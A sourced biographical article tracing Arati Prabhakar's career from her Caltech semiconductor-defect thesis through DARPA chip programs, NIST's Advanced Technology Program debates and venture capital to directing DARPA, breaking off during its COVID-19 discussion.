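# Arati Prabhakar: career from Caltech physics PhD to White House science adviser

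## Caltech, Congress and DARPA's semiconductor programs, 1979–1993

Arati Prabhakar (born 1959) is an American engineer and applied physicist who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from 1993 to 1997 and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) from 2012 to 2017. From October 2022 to January 2025 she was President Biden's science adviser and ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which is part of the White House. She also spent some fifteen years as an executive and venture capitalist in Silicon Valley, and in 2019 she founded a nonprofit called Actuate, according to Margonelli's *How Does This Country Do Big Things?* She began her career in Washington, where she spent two years in a research office of Congress and then seven at DARPA, managing research on computer chips.

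DARPA is the Defense Department agency that funds high-risk technology projects, mostly at companies and universities. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, is the country's measurement and standards laboratory. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. OSTP advises the president and coordinates science policy across agencies.

A DARPA program manager serves a limited term, choosing, funding and directing research projects toward a stated goal but not doing the laboratory work. Craig Fields, who directed the agency in 1989 and 1990, said in an interview for DARPA (2007) that most ideas came from program managers or contractors, and rarely from the armed services that would use the results. He said the agency pursued an idea only if a manager wanted to, and ended a project after three to five years unless its backers could show that the next few years would matter as much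 as the last.

Industrial policy is government action meant to strengthen particular industries or companies. Fuchs observes in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* that debate over it often splits between people who favor free markets and people who want government to choose technology winners. In 1980s Washington, calling a program industrial policy was close to an accusation, and Prabhakar's chip work got caught up in the debate.

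### The Caltech thesis

Prabhakar was born in New Delhi and came to the United States at three, a year after her mother had gone to Chicago to study. The family later moved to Lubbock, Texas. She said in *An Interview with Dr. Arati Prabhakar* that MIT and Rice both admitted her, but money was short, so she went to the local college, Texas Tech. She earned a degree in electrical engineering there in 1979 and a master's degree from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1980. She stayed at Caltech for a doctorate under the physicist Thomas McGill and became the first woman to earn a PhD in applied physics there.

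She studied deep-level defects in semiconductors. Electrons in a perfect semiconductor crystal cannot have energies within a certain range, called the band gap. Manufacturers add impurities whose energy levels lie just inside the edge of the gap, so that ordinary warmth frees their electrons to carry current. A deep-level defect is a stray atom or a fault in the lattice whose energy level lies far from either edge. It holds a charge tightly, so physicists also call it a trap. In a transistor, traps capture electrons that would otherwise carry current, and in a laser they let energy escape without producing light. According to the Mooney Lab's *Physics of Semiconductor Defects*, whether a new semiconductor material is commercially viable depends on controlling its defects.

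Deep level transient spectroscopy, the main technique of the thesis, detects traps through small changes in capacitance. The experimenter takes a diode and applies a reverse voltage, which sweeps the mobile electrons out of a layer near the junction. This empty layer acts like the gap in a capacitor, and its capacitance depends on the fixed charge inside it. A short pulse then lowers the voltage, electrons flood back in, and some of them fall into traps. When the reverse voltage returns, the free electrons leave almost at once, while the trapped ones stay until heat shakes them loose. As they escape, the capacitance creeps back to its resting value. For a trap at depth E below the upper edge of the gap, the rate of escape at temperature T is roughly

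e = A · T² · exp(−E / kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant and A depends on the material and the trap.

The instrument measures the capacitance at two fixed times after the pulse, t₁ and t₂, and records the difference while the sample slowly warms. The difference is near zero when the sample is very cold, because almost nothing escapes between the two readings, and when it is hot, because the traps have emptied before the first reading. In between, the difference peaks at the temperature where e = ln(t₂/t₁) / (t₂ − t₁). Repeating the scan with other pairs of times moves the peak, and the experimenter calculates E from the set of peaks. The height of a peak gives the concentration of traps.

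In *Investigations of Deep Level Defects in Semiconductor Material Systems* (1985), Prabhakar applied this to two groups of materials. The first was silicides, compounds of silicon with a metal that chipmakers use for electrical contacts. Heat during manufacture can degrade the contact or drive metal atoms into the silicon below, where they can act as traps. She heated platinum, palladium and nickel silicides on silicon to temperatures between 300 and 800°C. The platinum and palladium contacts showed no significant damage or contamination up to 700°C, but the nickel contacts withstood only 500°C. Later manufacturing steps must therefore stay within these limits.

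The second group was four alloys of indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus, with band gaps from 0.75 to 1.1 electron volts, which engineers use in long-wavelength optical devices. This was the first attempt to look for deep levels in these alloys. She found traps above the detection limit of 5 × 10¹³ per cubic centimeter, or very roughly one per billion atoms, in only one sample, and she attributed them to a fault in the underlying crystal. Lower concentrations could have gone undetected, but the result was good news for anyone hoping to build devices from these alloys.

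Published accounts give different years for Prabhakar's PhD. NIST's *Dr. Arati Prabhakar*, an official biography from her time as its director, gives 1984, as does Erickson. Caltech's record of the thesis gives 1985. ENGenious (2011), Caltech's engineering magazine, introduces her as "PhD '85" but quotes her saying that she graduated in '84. Since her fellowship in Washington began in 1984, she probably finished at Caltech that year and formally received the degree in 1985, which is the date to use for the thesis.

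By then she had decided against research. *Biden picks former NIST and DARPA head Arati Prabhakar as science adviser* (Thomas, 2022) quotes a 2020 interview in which she said the verbs of science were "know and understand" and that she preferred those of engineering, "solve and create." She told ENGenious that new PhDs were expected to go to a university or a laboratory such as IBM Research or Bell Labs, and that she wanted neither. She has given two accounts, which may well both be true, of how she found an alternative, a congressional fellowship. In 2011 she credited McGill with unexpectedly suggesting it. She later told Erickson that a mentor at Bell Labs had mailed her a newsletter clipping about the program.

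### Two years at the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment, since abolished, was an agency of Congress that explained technical subjects to lawmakers. In November 1984 the House science committee asked it for a paper on microelectronics research, and Prabhakar was the only analyst on the project staff. The resulting paper, *Microelectronics Research and Development* (1986), reported that Japanese companies had taken market share from American companies and cut into their profits. It also described signs that Japanese basic research was now ahead in some areas, including optoelectronics. According to the paper, research could not solve the American companies' immediate problems, but without it any short-term rescue would only delay their decline, and companies fighting to survive were the most likely to neglect research.

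Two of its technical findings bear on what she did next. Experts expected silicon circuits to keep shrinking for five to ten years, with their dimensions leveling off after about fifteen years at 0.1 to 0.2 microns (millionths of a meter). Chipmakers have since gone far below that. Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor that can make faster circuits than silicon but is harder to manufacture. Few experts expected it to replace silicon in digital electronics. They thought the two would serve different needs.

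The office's usefulness depended on setting out evidence without recommending a course, and Prabhakar told her 2020 interviewer that she respected this but "wanted to pick a direction and go." The paper's outside reviewers had included two DARPA officials: Richard Reynolds, who ran the Defense Sciences Office, and Sven Roosild, its assistant director for electronic sciences. DARPA recruited her in 1986 to work on electronics in the Defense Sciences Office, where she managed a gallium arsenide program under Roosild's direction. She told ENGenious that someone gave her $10 million to $20 million and told her to find the research in her area that would have the most impact.

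### Gallium arsenide

Electrons move about five times as readily through gallium arsenide as through silicon. Circuits made from it also need less power and resist radiation, which matters in satellites and weapons. In January 1988 DARPA invited companies to propose ways of replacing silicon parts in existing military equipment with digital gallium arsenide chips. *Silicon's Speedier Cousins* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989) names Prabhakar as the program manager. By then the agency had chosen nine defense contractors to upgrade eleven weapon systems, and three young companies, GigaBit Logic, TriQuint and Vitesse, supplied the chips.

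In one project, Martin Marietta was building a computer for a classified reconnaissance satellite. The computer's speed would rise from 75 million to 560 million operations a second with no change to its design or software. In other projects, Texas Instruments was working on the radar of the Navy's P-3C patrol aircraft, and E-Systems on a jam-resistant modem for an Army radio.

All eleven systems were already in production, which gave the new chips a ready market. A new chip technology stays expensive until someone buys it in volume, and few buyers will do that while the price is high. Roosild expected two of the Army projects to need hundreds of thousands of parts each. Using existing systems also limited the engineering risk. "We're taking one risk at a time," Prabhakar told the magazine. In a proven radio or radar, only the chip had to be shown to work. If the weapon had been new too,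 engineers would have had trouble telling what caused a failure.

Her cost estimates show why volume mattered. A blank three-inch gallium arsenide wafer cost $160 to $175, and processing and testing the devices on it added another $2,000. Because the blank wafer made up less than a tenth of the total cost, most of the savings had to come from getting more working chips out of each processed wafer. The industry was moving to four-inch wafers, which had nearly 80 percent more area. Silicon manufacturers had long used five-inch wafers.

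Even then, some in the industry had doubts about gallium arsenide. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray was building his next machine, the Cray 3, with gallium arsenide logic, but called the material "pretty horrible to work with." A manager at one of the main wafer suppliers complained of overcapacity at every level. Market researchers nonetheless forecast that sales of digital gallium arsenide chips would grow from $127 million in 1989 to $656 million in 1993.

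The digital program is easy to confuse with MIMIC (Microwave/Millimeter Wave Monolithic Integrated Circuits), a larger DARPA effort of the same years. MIMIC developed analog gallium arsenide chips that send and receive radar and radio signals, while Prabhakar's program dealt with chips that compute. Eliot Cohen managed MIMIC for most of its life, and DARPA spent half a billion dollars on it between 1988 and 1995, according to Stevenson's *DARPA rattles up a half century*.

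The analog chips were much more successful. Stevenson traces a line from MIMIC to cordless phones, then to mobile phones and companies with sales in the billions. On the digital side, GigaBit Logic never did very well, the Cray 3 never reached the market, and Vitesse turned to products for optical networks. Prabhakar did not dispute the outcome when she spoke at the Computer History Museum in 2014. According to notes on the talk, the IT History Society's *DARPA Director Arati Prabhakar in Conversation with John Markoff* (2014), the material's faster electrons never became a competitive advantage, while gallium arsenide flourished in radar and in the power amplifiers of cell phones. So the experts she had consulted in 1986 were right about digital chips. DARPA can fairly take credit for the cell-phone amplifier, but that credit belongs mostly to MIMIC and to earlier work on microwave devices,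 and only loosely to the program she ran.

### SEMATECH and 193-nanometer lithography

Most of the industry's trouble was in silicon, where DARPA worked mainly through SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies based in Austin, Texas. Semiconductor executives conceived it during the 1986 slump, Physics Today reported two years later. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987), published before Congress decided whether to join, explained that the consortium would work on manufacturing technology. Congress chose to join, and the companies and the government split the cost evenly, with about $100 million a year coming through DARPA. Prabhakar managed that federal support, Thomas writes. Fields remembered a "slow, confused start" followed by a great deal of good work, though as director of the agency that funded it, he was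 not a neutral judge.

She has made a larger claim for her part in lithography, which prints circuit patterns on a wafer with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. She told ENGenious that in the late 1980s, lithography at 193 nanometers was "sort of a pipe dream" because nobody had suitable lasers or optical materials. A lot of money was going into X-rays, but she did not find them promising. "So, we planted some seeds," she said, and by 2011 the tools that made cell-phone chips used the technology.

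Sources outside DARPA support the main point. The agency began funding a 193-nanometer lithography program at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1988. Laser Focus World's *Semiconductor manufacturers look to short wavelengths* says the money was for identifying the major issues and beginning to develop the technology. Rothschild's *Recent Trends in Optical Lithography* credits the laboratory with pioneering the method. That is the laboratory's view of its own work, but the engineering society IEEE also dedicated a historical milestone to the method there, according to the IEEE Boston Section's *Dedicating Three New IEEE Milestones* (2024). Prabhakar's personal role is harder to establish. NIST's biography lists advanced lithography among the programs for which she had strategic responsibility, which fits her account. But the evidence for her part in the decision to fund this early work is mainly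 that account, in which she says "we" and does not claim sole credit.

### The Gazelle affair

SEMATECH spread public money across the semiconductor industry, but in the spring of 1990 DARPA invested public money in a single company, and the gallium arsenide program became a national political story.

Gazelle Microcircuits, a small start-up in Santa Clara, California, had developed a programmable gallium arsenide chip that worked alongside standard silicon parts at twice their speed. Congress had recently authorized DARPA to make agreements that allowed it to recover its investments, and in April Fields used this authority to invest $4 million in Gazelle. In return, the government would receive royalties on Gazelle's chips or a share of the profit if the company sold stock. Thomas adds that DARPA gained access to intellectual property, that the money headed off investment from Japan, and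 that Prabhakar, as manager of the gallium arsenide work, was party to the deal.

Press reports focused on the Japanese angle, and critics called the award industrial policy. Fields lost his post before the end of the month. Physics Today reported in November 1990 that his superiors had told him he would be fired unless he resigned or accepted reassignment. He took a desk job in Pentagon research management, and in July became president of an electronics research consortium in Texas.

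The $4 million deal was less than half a percent of DARPA's $1.1 billion budget, so its size can hardly explain the reaction. Physics Today wrote only that the deal "apparently" led to Fields's removal, and it described months of quarreling beforehand. Fields had pushed the agency into high-definition television and other technologies with large civilian markets. He had also written to Commerce Department officials to recommend a Japanese-style industrial policy, and had criticized highly placed people "who think nothing is wrong." The Gazelle deal seems to have triggered his removal but not to have been the only cause. When DARPA's interviewer asked Fields in 2007 what had happened, he referred the interviewer to the public record.

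John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, Richard Darman, the budget director, and Michael Boskin, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, opposed him on principle because they did not want an agency picking industrial winners and losers. They accepted help to an industry in general, SEMATECH included, but held that the market should choose among new commercial technologies. The administration's technology policy statement that year, which Physics Today (1990) covered, defined the government's main role as providing good conditions for long-term growth, and warned against letting special interests divert resources from it. A deal like Gazelle's gives that warning some weight, because an agency with a stake in one chip company has a reason to prefer it to its rivals, and DARPA was already paying for weapons that used the rivals' chips.

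Fields's defenders thought this was bad for the country. The day after the Pentagon acted, eleven members of Congress from both parties, including Al Gore, wrote to demand his reinstatement and called the decision "at best shortsighted." *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor in June 1990, argued that the contract would make money for taxpayers and help Gazelle attract private capital, that NASA had held similar authority for years, and that start-ups would now readily sell themselves to foreign investors. The article also blamed lobbying by former officials with clients to protect, but it named none of them, so that claim carries little weight. Its better argument was that Japan and Europe were already supporting the same technologies, so American companies were not competing in the free market that the White House had in mind.

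Neither side could have known in 1990 how digital gallium arsenide would turn out. Silicon later prevailed, which supports the skeptics on this bet but does not settle whether DARPA should make such bets, since an agency that funds high-risk work expects many of its projects to fail.

The administration soon softened its position, and by 1992 it had signaled support for government funding of commercial technology if the work was "generic" enough to count as "precompetitive," meaning useful to a whole industry before companies turn it into rival products. *DRAM Scam* (1992), published in Reason, a magazine critical of such programs, attributed the shift largely to the president's science adviser, D. Allan Bromley, and gave as an example the Advanced Technology Program, which Prabhakar would soon oversee at NIST.

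The affair did Prabhakar no visible harm. Victor Reis replaced Fields in mid-November 1990, and Physics Today's *DARPA and Congress Staff Changes* reported that administration sources expected him to keep the agency out of trouble. Under Reis, DARPA still set up a new Microelectronics Technology Office and made Prabhakar its founding director. She ran it for about two years, with an annual budget of $300 million, one of the largest in the agency. Her office oversaw SEMATECH, lithography, optoelectronics, infrared sensors and neural networks. NIST's biography describes the office's mission as advanced microelectronics for national security "with an emphasis on dual-use technologies," meaning those with both military and civilian uses. Physics Today had given support for high-risk dual-use research as the reason for Fields's removal. Prabhakar left in May 1993, at 34, when President Clinton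 appointed her to direct NIST.

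## Directing NIST and working in Silicon Valley, 1993–2012

Prabhakar became NIST's tenth director on May 28, 1993, and was the first woman to hold the post. President Clinton wanted the measurement laboratory to put far more money into companies' research, and Thomas writes that the administration charged her with transforming NIST's relationship with industry. Clinton probably chose a DARPA office director because she was used to funding such research.

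In 1988, Congress had given NIST two programs to help American companies. The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) paid part of companies' costs for developing risky new technology, and what became the Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP) supported centers that advised small and medium-sized manufacturers. Clinton planned to expand both. NIST's total budget would rise from $384 million in fiscal 1993 to $1.4 billion in fiscal 1997, according to *FY95 Budget Request* (1994), from FYI, the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service. ATP alone would reach $750 million, according to *Federal R&D Funding Trends In Five Agencies* (Davey, 1997).

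At a July 1993 hearing on NIST's Maryland campus, a House subcommittee asked how this would affect the agency's own laboratories (AIP's FYI, *NIST Field Hearing*, 1993). Prabhakar replied that laboratory research was "a key part of how we help industry" and that the president wanted to double its budget, which had barely changed since the early 1970s.

The laboratories gained for a while. They had come to rely on contract work for other agencies, much of it only loosely tied to industry's needs. According to Davey, Prabhakar told NIST's advisory committee that this dependence had fallen from 35 percent to 22 percent by fiscal 1995. Between fiscal 1993 and 1995, Congress also provided more than $200 million for construction, because some aging buildings could no longer control temperature, humidity and vibration well enough for the research inside them.

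### How the Advanced Technology Program worked

ATP paid for work that was past basic research but not yet ready for the market. Under the terms described in *The Advanced Technology Program* (Schacht 2008), a single company could receive up to $2 million over three years, for direct research costs only. A joint venture could receive support for up to five years, with no fixed ceiling, if the partners paid more than half the cost. Under the program's later rules, a large company applying alone had to pay at least 60 percent. Universities and federal laboratories could take part in joint projects, but only companies could receive the grant. A foreign-owned company could apply if it was incorporated in the United States and its parent's home country gave American firms similar opportunities.

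Under the program's law, companies incorporated in the United States also owned any resulting patents, and the government could reserve a free license for its own use.

Federal and academic experts generally reviewed a proposal's science, and people from the private sector assessed its business plan. Until August 1994 every competition was open to all fields. In 1995 NIST moved part of the program to focused competitions, each in a technical area it had chosen with industry. Prabhakar had described this plan, which is close to the way a DARPA program manager works, at the 1993 hearing, where she said she hoped for coordinated sets of proposals aimed at a single goal.

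### The award to Vitesse

Vitesse Semiconductor, which had supplied chips to DARPA's gallium arsenide program, won $2 million in ATP's 1993 general competition. There is no sign that Prabhakar took part in the choice. The company added $4.6 million of its own, and the project ran from March 1994 to the end of 1996.

*Vitesse Semiconductor Corporation*, an ATP case study, describes the main aim as a gallium arsenide "supermicroprocessor" for supercomputers and workstations. Existing gallium arsenide chips drew so much power that the wiring to supply it crowded out the wiring for signals. Designers therefore needed several chips to match one silicon chip, and signals lost time traveling between them. A single, denser chip would remove that delay.

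Vitesse gave up on the processor within a year. The supercomputer market had shrunk steeply, and Convex Computers, the source of half of Vitesse's revenue, had serious losses. Vitesse would also have had to commit to one of several rival processor designs and supply the software for it, at a cost of up to $30 million. At Vitesse's request, ATP let it concentrate instead on two secondary aims: transceivers, which send and receive data over networks, and chips for the machines that test other chips.

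The resulting chips did the same work with half the area and half the power of the earlier ones, and held four times as much memory. Vitesse came to earn about 80 percent of its revenue from transceivers, which it sold to telephone equipment makers such as Lucent and Ericsson, and the rest from chips for test equipment. A tester must run faster than the chip it tests, so gallium arsenide's speed was worth paying for. According to the case study, every Intel Pentium processor went through a tester containing Vitesse chips.

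ATP gave the project three stars out of four. Ray Milano of Vitesse told the program that its money had been essential to continuing the work. This is plausible because Vitesse's main customer was in trouble, but a grant recipient also has an incentive to say so. The reviewers had backed a proposal whose main market soon collapsed, and the project succeeded because ATP let the company change its plans. The case study draws on interviews from 1999, before the telecommunications crash of 2001, so its favorable forecast is poor evidence of how long the success lasted.

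### The Manufacturing Extension Partnership

MEP advised manufacturers but did not fund them. Schacht (2004) explains in *Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* that nonprofit, state and local organizations competed to run the centers. At first, NIST paid up to half of a center's costs, and states, industry and clients' fees covered the rest. Staff assessed factories, helped with individual engineering problems and advised on software, finance and marketing.

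Congress had expected the centers to pass on advanced technology from federal laboratories and to support themselves after six years. In 1991 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that this technology was too expensive, untested and complex for most small manufacturers, who needed proven equipment and basic business help. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manufacturing Extension Partnership Program* (2019) recounts that the centers changed their services accordingly. By late 1996 the network had grown from seven centers to 78, counting those newly funded, partly because NIST took over 36 that the Defense Department had started.

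When GAO surveyed manufacturers in 1995, about 73 percent of the 551 that replied said the centers' help had improved their business, and 15 percent saw no effect. In a 1996 follow-up, companies that paid fees were half as likely as those that paid nothing to call the effect extremely positive. These are clients' opinions, with no comparison group of similar companies that got no help. They suggest that most clients found the centers useful, but don't show whether clients would have paid the full price.

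### The money and the argument over it

The table gives appropriations in millions of dollars. The program figures come from Schacht's two reports, and the NIST totals come from Davey and from *NIST Fiscal Year 1994 Final Conference Report* (1993), in AIP's FYI. A federal fiscal year begins the previous October, so fiscal 1994 was the first full budget year of Prabhakar's tenure.

| Fiscal year | ATP | MEP | All of NIST | Share of the two programs |
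|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 67.9 | 16.9 | 384 | 22% |
| 1994 | 199.5 | 30.3 | 519 | 44% |
| 1995, as first approved | 431 | 90.6 | 853 | 61% |
| 1995, after cuts | 340.5 | 74.3 | 700 | 59% |
| 1996 | 221 | 80 | under 588 | over 51% |
| 1997 | 225 | 95 | 588 | 54% |

Within two years, then, an agency built around its laboratories was spending most of its money outside them.

The case for ATP rests on the fact that a company seldom captures all the benefit of its research. If it develops a method that a whole industry can use, its rivals gain too, so it will spend less on such work than would be worthwhile for the country. Entrepreneurs with ATP awards made a version of this argument to Congress in March 1995, at hearings described in *Two House Panels Contemplate the Fate of NIST Technology Programs* (AIP's FYI, 1995). They said their technologies were too immature for venture capitalists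 and too general for one company to earn back the cost. Mary Good, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for technology, added that long-term research had fallen in a decade from about 20 percent of industry's research spending to less than 8 percent.

Opponents called the programs corporate welfare. They argued, as critics of the Gazelle deal had in 1990, that markets choose technologies better than officials do, and that giving officials discretion invites political interference. They also thought such programs rewarded well-written proposals over important technology. Edward Hudgins of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the House that the country already had a market that "produces world-class technology."

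Prabhakar answered that ATP did not pick winners and losers, because companies proposed the ideas and private experts helped judge them. "It does not instruct industry as to where to make the investments," she said. NIST did not design the projects, but it still had to choose among the applicants, and in the new focused competitions it also chose the fields, even if it consulted industry first. Her stronger argument was that many recipients were small companies that could not compete globally on their own.

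### What the evaluations found

Much of the dispute was about whether companies would have done the research without ATP funding. ATP's selection rules made this question hard to avoid, because reviewers looked for projects with commercial promise, which private investors may also be willing to fund.

NIST concluded in 1994 that the program had stimulated research that would not otherwise have happened. GAO replied in May 1995 that NIST's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. In January 1996 GAO published a comparison of winners with applicants who had narrowly missed an award. According to Schacht, half of the winners said they would have continued without ATP's money. Half of the near winners had gone ahead without it, though more slowly. About 63 percent of applicants had not looked for money elsewhere, but roughly half of those who had looked heard from investors that their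 projects were too risky or too far from a product.

These figures suggest that ATP paid for some research that needed the money and some that did not. The winners' answers are especially strong evidence because companies that have taken grants have a reason to say they needed them. Similarly, in NIST's April 2000 survey, only 24 percent of respondents said they would not have undertaken their projects at all without ATP, and most of the others said the work would have gone much more slowly.

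GAO argued that month that the flaw lay in the selection process. ATP excluded reviewers with a stake in the field to avoid conflicts of interest, and companies guard their research plans closely, so the program was unlikely to know when another company was already doing the same work. A study from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly found that ATP had "only limited success" in choosing projects that could not attract private money.

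The most favorable review came from the National Research Council, which studied ATP at NIST's request after a Senate mandate. *The Advanced Technology Program*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore headed the steering committee. In 2001 the council concluded that ATP was meeting its legislative goals, according to SSTI, a group that follows regional technology policy. The council also approved of the program's peer review. Its endorsement deserves weight, but a program can meet its legislative goals and still spend part of its money on research that companies would have funded themselves. By the end of 2007 ATP had put about $2.4 billion into 824 projects, and NIST counted more than 60 percent of the program's projects as having led to commercial products or processes. That is a good rate for risky research, but it doesn't show whether companies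 would have funded the projects without ATP.

### The Republican Congress and her departure

In November 1994, when the evaluations had hardly begun, Republicans won control of Congress on promises to cut spending. Robert Walker, the new chairman of the House Science Committee, said he favored ending ATP. The administration nonetheless asked for $491 million for the program in fiscal 1996, the largest request yet.

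Congress first took back money it had already approved, including $90 million from ATP in the spring of 1995. On April 6 Good and Prabhakar defended the program before Senator Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican. AIP's FYI called their presentations "stellar," and Gramm told them that what they were talking about was now "totally clear" in his mind. But by the end of June one House panel had voted to phase ATP out and another had left it out of NIST's authorizing bill. The House and Senate budget resolutions called for abolishing the whole Commerce Department.

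Clinton vetoed the department's spending bill on December 19, 1995, partly because it contained no new money for ATP. Halfway through the fiscal year, he and Congress settled on $221 million. For the next year, according to *Advanced Technology Program* (2000), from AIP's FYI, Clinton requested $345 million, House appropriators proposed $110.5 million and their Senate counterparts proposed $60 million. The program received $225 million, little more than the year before. NIST's budget for 1997 was about two-fifths of the $1.4 billion in the original plan. Congress also provided no new construction money that year and delayed a planned laboratory building.

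Prabhakar began maternity leave in late January 1997, and Robert Hebner ran the agency in her absence. That spring she resigned to join Raychem, a company in Menlo Park, California. Physics Today's *NIST and DOD Research Chiefs Depart; OSTP Gets Help* linked her departure to the uncertain future of the "beleaguered" ATP. In her 2020 oral history for the American Institute of Physics, she gave personal and professional reasons for the move to California. The stalled expansion may well have been among her reasons, but there is no good evidence that it drove her out.

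ATP continued for ten years after her directorship ended. From fiscal 2000, the House repeatedly passed spending bills with no money for it, but the final bills repeatedly restored some. In 2007 Congress replaced it with the Technology Innovation Program, which addressed one of the main objections to ATP by excluding large companies. Congress ended the new program's funding in fiscal 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2013).

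MEP lasted longer. It spread modest sums across every state and gave companies no cash, which made it harder to attack as a subsidy to favored firms. In 1998 Congress dropped the rule that federal support for a center had to end after six years. Presidents George W. Bush and Trump proposed ending federal support, but Congress appropriated $140 million for fiscal 2019.

### Raychem, Interval and U.S. Venture Partners

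Prabhakar joined Raychem, which made specialty materials and electronic components, as senior vice president and chief technology officer. After about a year, she moved to Interval Research, a Silicon Valley laboratory financed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, where she rose from vice president to president and focused on broadband.

In February 2001, after the dot-com boom, she joined the venture capital firm U.S. Venture Partners. She told Buyouts in *QA With Arati Prabhakar* that investors had not needed a technical background during the boom, but that physical technology and devices would now create the value. She was confident in her judgment of technology but called it "one piece of the puzzle," and she hoped her partners would teach her the rest, including how to tell whether a technology could become a business.

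She also planned to draw on federal research to find companies, and after working at NIST and DARPA she knew that research better than most investors. The government was spending more than $90 billion a year on it, and in siliconindia's *Uncle Sam's Secret Goldmine* (2001), she said she would look through it with "market-colored glasses" for ideas that could support a new company.

Over the next ten years she found start-ups and sat on their boards, according to the Computer History Museum's *Arati Prabhakar*. Thomas writes that her investments centered on semiconductors and later extended to solar cells and battery management. Greentech Media's *New DARPA Chief, Former Cleantech VC Arati Prabhakar* lists the battery maker Contour Energy Systems and the research company Intermolecular among the firm's holdings but does not credit her with either deal. The fields she invested in are therefore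 better documented than her individual investments, and there is too little evidence to judge how good an investor she was.

She found the work educational but grueling, and later said, "I know very few happy venture capitalists." She told Erickson that making money, an investor's "prime directive," can be honorable work, but that public service had let her do more that mattered. In her 2011 interview with ENGenious, she said that paying for energy research was not enough, because new technology also needed a domestic market. Without one, she said, the American advantage would "wither away." ATP, unlike DARPA's gallium arsenide program, had offered companies money for development but no customers.

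### The link to Solyndra

In July 2012 Wired's Danger Room blog obtained an internal memo announcing that Prabhakar would direct DARPA, and mentioned Solyndra in its report. Nextgov's *DARPA to get a new director* (2012) recounted that U.S. Venture Partners had backed the solar company, which collapsed in August 2011 after receiving $528 million in federally guaranteed loans. Republicans had made the failure a symbol of what happens when government bets on companies.

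Prabhakar had been a partner in the firm's information technology and energy practice until 2011, according to Greentech Media, so Solyndra fell within her part of the business, but no closer link is documented. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet that warned of renewed cronyism charges over her appointment, acknowledged that there was "no indication" she had been involved with Solyndra at the firm. The Energy Department issued the loan guarantee in 2009, while she was in private business. She started at DARPA on July 30, 2012.

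## Directing DARPA and founding Actuate, 2012–2022

When Prabhakar took over DARPA in July 2012, it had a budget of almost $3 billion and about 200 government employees. NIST had employed 3,200 people on a fraction of that money. DARPA needed few employees because outsiders did the research. She told Marketplace's *DARPA looks to biotechnology for next innovations* (2014) that she needed only 100 program managers at a time, but had to recruit new ones every year because most stayed three to five years. In a 2022 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, she reported more than 150 new programs under her leadership.

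In October 2012, Prabhakar told Navy researchers and contractors that DARPA should aim to produce breakthrough military capabilities, give the United States technology that its adversaries lacked, and stay healthy as an institution (Pellerin, 2012, *New Director Details Elements of DARPA's Future Success*). Her example of a new capability was a long-range anti-ship missile that could find its target without GPS. She added that no single weapon would transform warfare.

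The second aim was harder than it had been during her first period at the agency, because chips, software and networking equipment were now sold worldwide and an adversary could buy much of what the Pentagon bought. One response was to combine these parts better than anyone else could, and DARPA worked on ways to connect weapons and sensors that were not designed to work together. The other was to look for fields in which the country could still get ahead and stay there for years or even decades. Prabhakar named engineering biology as a candidate.

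### The Biological Technologies Office

DARPA already had biology programs in its defense sciences and microsystems offices. On April 1, 2014, DARPA (2014) announced a Biological Technologies Office to bring biology together with engineering and computer science. Prabhakar had told a House subcommittee the week before that biology was "nature's ultimate innovator." The office's first director was Geoffrey Ling, a neurologist and retired Army colonel. According to Laursen's *DARPA redesign*, the office inherited 23 programs and had about $250 million for 2015, roughly a twelfth of the agency's budget. Biology now had its own leadership and a standing equal to that of electronics, though DARPA still structured programs and awarded money in the same way.

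The best-known work she inherited was on artificial limbs. DARPA had paid for robotic arms delicate enough to pick up a grape, and for research on how neurons in the brain control movement. Surgeons then placed small arrays of electrodes on the brains of quadriplegic volunteers, who used the signals to move the arms. Prabhakar told Marketplace that the next step was to send touch and temperature signals back into the nervous system. Asked about enhancing healthy people, she said it made sense to begin with restoring lost function, but she plainly expected the research to go further.

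She also told Marketplace that new techniques might "outpace the spread of infectious disease." The Pandemic Prevention Platform, which Thomas credits her with launching, was an attempt to do this with antibodies. An injected antibody protects almost at once, while a vaccine takes weeks to train the immune system, but the antibody's protection lasts only weeks or months.

The process begins with blood from someone who has recovered from the new virus. Each of that person's B cells, a type of immune cell, makes one kind of antibody. Researchers screen the cells for antibodies that stop the virus, read the genes for the best ones and, if necessary, alter those genes to make the antibodies more potent. Manufacturers normally grow antibodies in vats of living cells, which is slow. DARPA instead wanted to inject people with DNA or RNA carrying the antibody genes, so that their own bodies would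 make the antibodies. It aimed to have protective doses ready within 60 days of identifying a virus. DARPA opened the program to proposals in early 2017, just after Prabhakar left, so her successors ran it.

### COVID-19 and the quarrel with the NIH

The pandemic tested this work within three years. AbCellera, a Canadian company in the antibody program, searched for antibodies in blood from one of the first Americans to recover from COVID-19. The drugmaker Eli Lilly began testing one of them in patients about three months later, in June 2020. That was remarkably fast, but Lilly made the antibody in the ordinary way and did not use the most radical part of DARPA's plan, which was to inject the antibody's genes. Regulators authorized the drug that November but withdrew authorization for using it alone the following April, because new variants of the virus were resistant.

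In 2013, DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went into its first volunteer in March 2020. Prabhakar wrote that year that the first new vaccines and antibodies to enter trials "came from our programs." The claim is fair for Moderna and Lilly. In her résumé for the Senate Commerce Committee, she went further, crediting an RNA platform that DARPA "kick-started" with enabling the fastest vaccine development ever. DARPA did back RNA vaccines when few others would, but some of that work began before her directorship, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, helped design Moderna's vaccine. The Pfizer vaccine, which American regulators authorized first, used technology from the German company BioNTech.

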